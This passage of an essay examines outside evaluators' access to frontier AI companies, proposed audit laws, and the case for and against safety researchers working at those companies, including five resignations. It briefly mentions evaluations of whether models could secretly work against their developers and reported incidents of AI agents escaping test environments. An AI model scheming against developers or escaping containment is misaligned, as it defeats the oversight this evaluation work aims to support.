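| What they can see | Internal code, documents and some staff, with an escort | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | Models, data and staff that OpenAI approves for each assessment |
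| What they can't see | Not published in detail | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages |
| Publication | A broad summary, with redactions they couldn't disclose | No company veto; METR may publicly question redactions | Own conclusions, after redaction of confidential information |

Anthropic's terms are clearly the best of the three. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR's staff have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. But the access excludes model architecture, which could matter a great deal. Whether a model keeps its reasoning in words depends partly on its design, and METR might have to infer from the model's behaviour what any engineer on the project could tell it.

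METR is also the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has three levels of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit at this level, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

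OpenAI chose Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's six people will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower job than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of some of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

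Mowshowitz welcomes these projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A company could pass all four assessments and still have ignored its testers before its last launch. Apollo must also tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it and isn't on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Few people would report a manager on those terms, especially after the October firings. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is a reasonable defense of a first attempt, but Altman had promised much more.

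### Government testers and audit laws

The UK AI Security Institute is the best-placed outsider in one respect, because British taxpayers fund it. Its access has also gone beyond ordinary early access to models. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI supported its work on biological misuse by giving it versions of models with some protections removed, internal policy documents, and monitoring models whose reasoning it could read. They met weekly, and the Institute submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports. The Institute is willing to publish unwelcome results, as it did with Astra. But OpenAI's agreements with the Institute and CAISI are voluntary.

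No law yet requires companies to host embedded evaluators. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and describe any use of outside assessors, but it doesn't require an audit. The White House accord commits its signatories to independent reviews but doesn't specify how to carry them out. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, more than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators from company reprisals.

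State bills have tried to fill the gap. SB 315 in Illinois is aimed at audits of the developers, while two California bills, in their 2025 versions, dealt mostly with the auditors:

- AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct.
- SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have gained a defence in lawsuits over harm caused by its models.

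SB 813 gives companies a strong reason to seek certification without requiring it. But the certifying bodies would compete for the same few customers, so a developer could look for the most lenient one. The attorney general would have to be ready to withdraw approval from a body whose standards slipped, which takes technical staff that few state offices have. Compulsory audits would prevent companies from refusing, but a company that could pick its auditor could still look for a lenient one.

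### Who can afford to publish bad news?

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way bank regulators keep inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. But METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas bank inspectors work for a public agency with a legal right to the records, and a bank that dislikes the findings can't end the inspection.

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which several companies took part, acknowledges that METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. According to a reader's summary of one footnote, any company could have left the process without public notice, and METR set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions. Silent exits would mislead the public even if every published report were accurate. If ten companies agreed to an assessment and the three with serious problems pulled out, the public would see only seven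 reassuring reports.

Companies can also withdraw access for good reasons. Anthropic did so when it halted outside cyber evaluations after its models' breaches, but this kept outsiders from testing the models when there was most reason to test them. Anthropic has since resumed the evaluations with new requirements for the outside testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

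Money is a smaller problem for METR than for other assessors. It takes no payment from the companies for its evaluations, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It does accept free use of their models, worth roughly $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation alone. OpenAI pays some assessors in cash or subsidised computing power, and says that payment never depends on the results, according to Stan Ventures. An assessor who needs the next contract may still be careful not to offend the company. Goodfire is the most awkward case, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which counts in its favour.

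Financial auditing had a similar problem. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit. It also required members of an audit team to wait a year before becoming top finance officers at the company they audited, unless the company changes auditors.

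AI has no equivalent rule, and people move in both directions. Korbak and Balesni both joined OpenAI from outside assessors, and Balesni's old employer, Apollo, now assesses the company. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI. These moves have advantages, since someone who has worked inside a company knows where to look. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) sets criteria for independence that exclude evaluators who hold shares in the company they assess. That exclusion covers former employees who kept their stock, but not an assessor who hopes for a job at the company next year at several times her present pay. A one-year wait would help, though it might make it harder for a small organisation like METR to recruit people who want to keep that option open.

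## Should people who worry about AI risk work at these companies?

An assessor at METR who could earn several times as much at a frontier company has to decide where she would do more good. The best-known advice for people in her position is *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that helps people choose careers that benefit society. The article's overall verdict, last substantially revised in August 2024, is "it's complicated". It recommends jobs at these companies to some readers but warns that other jobs there could do extreme harm.

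### What a careful person can do inside

80,000 Hours sorts jobs by what they mainly achieve. It favours technical safety research, some governance research, writing and applying the rules for releasing models, and information security. It thinks people in these jobs can reduce risk even if their company is making things worse overall. For example, stopping thieves from taking a powerful model is good whoever built it. It also sees the companies' models and compute as a reason to work there. Most other jobs, including sales, fundraising and training bigger models, mainly help the company move faster, and it advises worried people to avoid them unless they strongly trust the company's leaders.

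Some employees can also shape how a model behaves by default. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He acknowledges a good objection to this work in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which is that most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from models that disobey such a document, and better wording won't fix disobedience. He replies that an obedient model could still do damage if its instructions were badly chosen, and that the instructions also affect other risks, such as people using AI to seize power.

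*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) makes the most modest version of the argument for having careful people at these companies. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, imagines a company that is in a hurry and only claims to care about misalignment, but employs ten people who take it seriously. They have little political capital, so their safety measures must be cheap, use little compute and cause their colleagues little trouble. They could add safeguards, collect evidence of danger, or do alignment research that other companies can use. Shlegeris thinks even this small group could reduce the risk substantially.

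In the discussion under *Ten people on the inside*, a researcher with experience at Google doubted this, because almost every useful safety measure makes somebody else's work harder. The main exception he could think of was checking the logs of a company's own AI use after the event. He also disagreed with Shlegeris about compute. Ten people among a thousand researchers might expect 1% of the company's compute. Shlegeris had assumed 3% for a persuasive group, while the sceptic guessed 0.3%, since the company would value their work less than everyone else's. The Hugging Face breach supports the sceptic to some extent, since OpenAI's tests continued after staff noticed the problem.

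Evan Hubinger stays at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, despite putting the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, as quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Someone who believes that has a strong reason to work on such a plan, and Anthropic is one of the few places with the models to test it on.

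### The case against, and the replies

The main objection to working at a frontier company is that nearly everyone there helps it build more powerful models sooner, which leaves less time to make them safe. 80,000 Hours calls this argument very powerful, but thinks much alignment research reduces risk on balance even when it also speeds up AI. It adds that slowing down now could backfire, because if the world's supply of chips kept growing while research stood still, progress might be much more sudden when research resumed.

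80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* collects 11 experts' answers on whether people who worry about AI risk should take jobs that directly advance capabilities. One of them argued that a single recruit barely matters, since about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. This isn't very convincing, because far fewer people train the largest models than attend such a conference, and the same reasoning would make one extra safety researcher look negligible too. 80,000 Hours is also wary of the argument, because it could excuse almost any harmful job.

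Safety researchers may also lend a company credibility it hasn't earned. Carlsmith responded to this concern by publishing an essay that set out the limits of his endorsement. He thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He defends joining Anthropic anyway because he expects it to do more good than harm, and because someone can do good work inside an organisation that is harmful overall. One reader said the essay read like a full justification for turning the job down. Another thought Carlsmith had weighed the same arguments differently.

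Few recruits publish anything like that, and outsiders mostly see that worried people are willing to work there. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic from OpenAI in 2026, and Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Anthropic's reputation for safety was part of the attraction. Coxon worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. If the article is right, the reputation that safety staff had helped to build also helped Anthropic recruit someone to make its models more capable.

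A safety researcher who holds shares also loses money when her findings delay a product. 80,000 Hours advises people to keep savings and friends outside the company so that they can leave. Carlsmith wrote that he would accept shares for now, partly because of how much he could donate and partly for ordinary reasons such as helping his family. Another Anthropic employee said he had made a legally binding pledge to give half of his shares to charity. Such a pledge reduces the personal stake, but someone who plans to fund safety research by selling shares still has a reason to want the price high.

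The same employee thought his friends, his status and his secure job biased him much more than the shares did. Daniel Kokotajlo similarly told Goldman after leaving OpenAI that what counts as a reasonable view in a company depends on what most people there think and on their incentives. Outside advisers also have ties to the companies. 80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

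Carlsmith negotiated the limits on his speech before he started at Anthropic. The company approves what he publishes about his work there, and he can write freely about anything else if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. A well-known writer can probably get these terms more easily than a new graduate.

He has no real answer to the worry that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, and says he is "biting the bullet". In 2025, one person was about 3% of METR's staff of 30 and 2.5% of the 40 safety researchers counted at Anthropic. If Anthropic's team has since grown in proportion to the company, one person is now less than 0.5% of it. Shlegeris also thinks an extra person adds much less to safety measures at Anthropic than at a company with few safety staff, where he usually advises people not to quit.

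Some people who want governments to halt frontier AI think Carlsmith should have lobbied for an international treaty instead. He agrees that the world needs restraint, but points out that a pause is most useful if somebody uses the time to make AI safe. He also thinks companies can support restraint by publishing evidence of danger and backing regulation, but he is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing this at crippling cost to its business.

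### A replaceability example with invented numbers

If a company would fill the post anyway, what matters is how much better the new recruit is than the next candidate. She also gives up the work she would have done elsewhere. The value of taking the job is therefore

value = (*a* − *b*) − *c*

where *a* is the good she would do in the job, *b* is the good the next candidate would do in it, and *c* is the outside work that nobody else would do if she left. Suppose a researcher called Ana would do 10 points of good at the company and the next candidate would do 7, while Ana's present job at a non-profit is worth 4. All these numbers are invented.

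| Assumption | *a* | *b* | *c* | Value of taking the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 7 | 4 | −1 |
| The next candidate is much weaker | 10 | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Somebody else would do most of Ana's outside work | 10 | 7 | 1 | +2 |
| The company would hire both of them | 10 | 0 | 4 | +6 |
| The job mainly does harm, and Ana is better at it | −10 | −7 | 4 | −7 |

In the starting case, Ana should stay where she is, even though she is the better candidate and the company job is worth more than twice as much as her own. The answer changes if the next candidate would do less than 6 points of good. It also depends on what the rejected candidate does instead. If he took an outside job and did 2 points of good there that nobody else would have done, the starting case would become +1, and Ana should take the company job.

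The result changes most if we assume that the company would hire both. 80,000 Hours thinks talent is a substantial bottleneck for these companies, given how much they pay and how fast they hire. Anthropic's staff, for example, grew more than fivefold in under two years. But safety researchers also share a limited supply of chips. If Ana's projects displaced 5 points' worth of her new colleagues' work, the +6 would fall to +1.

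The better Ana is at harmful work, the more harm she adds, as the last row of the table shows. This is a problem for people who use replaceability to excuse a harmful job, on the grounds that somebody else would do it anyway. 80,000 Hours makes the same point, and thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be given much weight. The numbers do seem hard to estimate, but an applicant can ask about some of the assumptions. She can ask the hiring manager whether the post would stay empty without her, and her present employer how long it would take to replace her.

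### Five people who left

People who resign from these companies have tried working there, as one side of the argument recommends. The five in the table left for different reasons and with very different results.

| Person | Job and departure | What they did next | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, OpenAI, April 2024 | Refused the exit agreement; now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | OpenAI released most former staff from its ban on criticism |
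| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness, OpenAI, October 2024 | Founded AVERI, which works on outside checks of AI companies | OpenAI broke up his team |
| Mrinank Sharma | Safeguards researcher, Anthropic, February 2026 | Said he hoped to study poetry | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause later that month, with no known link |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic, September 2026 | Gave interviews and joined a protest; plans to work for a non-profit | Politicians responded, and Altman and Amodei endorsed pacing |
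| David Robinson | Lead writer of safety reports, OpenAI, October 2026 | Published an essay in The Atlantic | OpenAI cited its growing work with outside evaluators, which it had already promised |

Kokotajlo's account is the best evidence for both sides. He told Goldman that he had learned useful things at OpenAI, had probably made a positive difference, and didn't regret joining. But he regretted staying so long, since he had thought of leaving before the board crisis of November 2023. His account also bears on whether insiders can prepare the way for regulation. He said the plan in 2022 was to measure the long-term risks, get companies to make voluntary commitments, and use those as a template for law. When California's legislature considered such a law in 2024, OpenAI opposed it. Kokotajlo and William Saunders wrote to the bill's sponsor that the company's complaints did not seem to be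 in good faith. The governor vetoed the bill, and the letter had less effect than Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

Brundage left OpenAI on good terms, having already told executives what he thought it needed to do. He considered some limits on publishing reasonable for a company and had helped to write OpenAI's, but they had become too restrictive for him. He also told colleagues that OpenAI needed employees who cared about its mission and would speak up. His departure is evidence that the case for working at such a company can change during a career, but it doesn't imply that joining was a mistake.

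Sharma had led Anthropic's study of sycophancy. In his resignation letter, he warned that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises as well as AI, and described how hard it was for people to act on their values under pressure. He didn't accuse Anthropic of a particular failure, so it is hard to tell what the company could have done to keep him.

Coxon, by contrast, was not on the safety staff, though people often cite his resignation as if he had been. He held the kind of job that 80,000 Hours tells worried people to avoid. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have begun to vest, and said he had not seen the company compromise on safety. He feared that competition would force it to cut corners later. His resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, contrasted his two employers.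 He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger, whereas Anthropic's staff understood it but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

He urged researchers who remained to "call for different conditions", Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports. That appeal can only work if some worried people stay, at least for a while. Forlini (2026) complained that he hadn't told the public what to do about the danger. By November he had a clearer answer, saying outside Anthropic's headquarters that only political action would slow the companies, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

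Coxon's shares in OpenAI are an uncomfortable illustration of the argument about money. He called them "blood money" at a Stanford event on 9 November but seemed reluctant to part with them. After people mocked him online, he promised to give everything they earned him to AI safety organisations. He had already given up his Anthropic shares, so he was hardly greedy, yet he still found it difficult. Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) reports that most of his former Anthropic colleagues became multimillionaires when the company went public on 19 November, so they will face a harder version of the same choice.

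Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture, particularly its "unimpeded optimism" that it could solve problems as they arose. According to Mint, he asked companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones. Both proposals depend on people inside the companies, because the companies would have to hire or consult those experts and most researchers could not do the science without access to the newest models.

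The five mostly objected to the speed of development, or to how little their advice affected the people in charge. None has called the safety work itself worthless, and none has said they left because a manager ordered them to hide a dangerous result. Their objections are a reason to doubt that one more worried employee will change a company's direction. They are much weaker evidence against jobs whose value lies in the research, since other companies can use a good monitoring method even if the employer ignores its inventor.

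### Counting the departures

People leave jobs all the time, so a count of resignations should be compared with normal turnover. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Those figures cover all staff, and imply that about 11% of recruits leave Anthropic each year and about 18% leave OpenAI. At Anthropic's rate, a safety team of 225 would lose about 24 people a year even if nothing were wrong. If one in ten of them wrote a critical farewell, a new one would appear about every five months.

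OpenAI's losses in 2024 were much larger than that. At its normal rate, a team of 30 would lose about four people in eight months, but by Kokotajlo's count its AGI safety staff lost about 14. In another small sample, a journalist who covered Brundage's departure checked four papers Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020, and found that only five of their 29 OpenAI authors were still at the company in late 2024. That is a loss of roughly a third of the remaining authors each year, but it includes some of the people who left together to found Anthropic.

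Publicity is an even worse guide than headcounts. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports about 1 million views in two days for Sharma's resignation post, 6.1 million for Jan Leike's in 2024, and more than 100 million within days for Coxon's, although Coxon revealed no secrets. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was readier to listen by September, after months of growing opposition to data centres. Once a post is popular, people also tend to believe it because others seem to. Gizmodo reports that Coxon also attributed the attention to timing, since his post followed several incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments.

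The timing seems to have mattered politically. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty. This does not mean that Anthropic had become a hundred times more dangerous since Sharma left.

Many people also leave without saying anything in public. Shlegeris has talked to many who left leading AI companies because they thought the companies were not cautious enough, and most had not directly criticised their employers. They had mainly found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. Even a public explanation can be hard for outsiders to classify. One former OpenAI employee said that distrust of the company's leaders was a significant reason for leaving but that bad safety policies were not.

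The silence of those who stay is just as ambiguous. They may be satisfied, or they may be protecting their shares or their influence. Departures also change the average opinion of the people left behind. If seven members of a team of ten support their company and the three who think it is reckless quit, support rises from 70% to 100% although nobody has changed their mind. An applicant who asks the remaining seven will therefore get a more favorable answer than the original ten would have given. She would do better to also talk to people who left, including those who left quietly.
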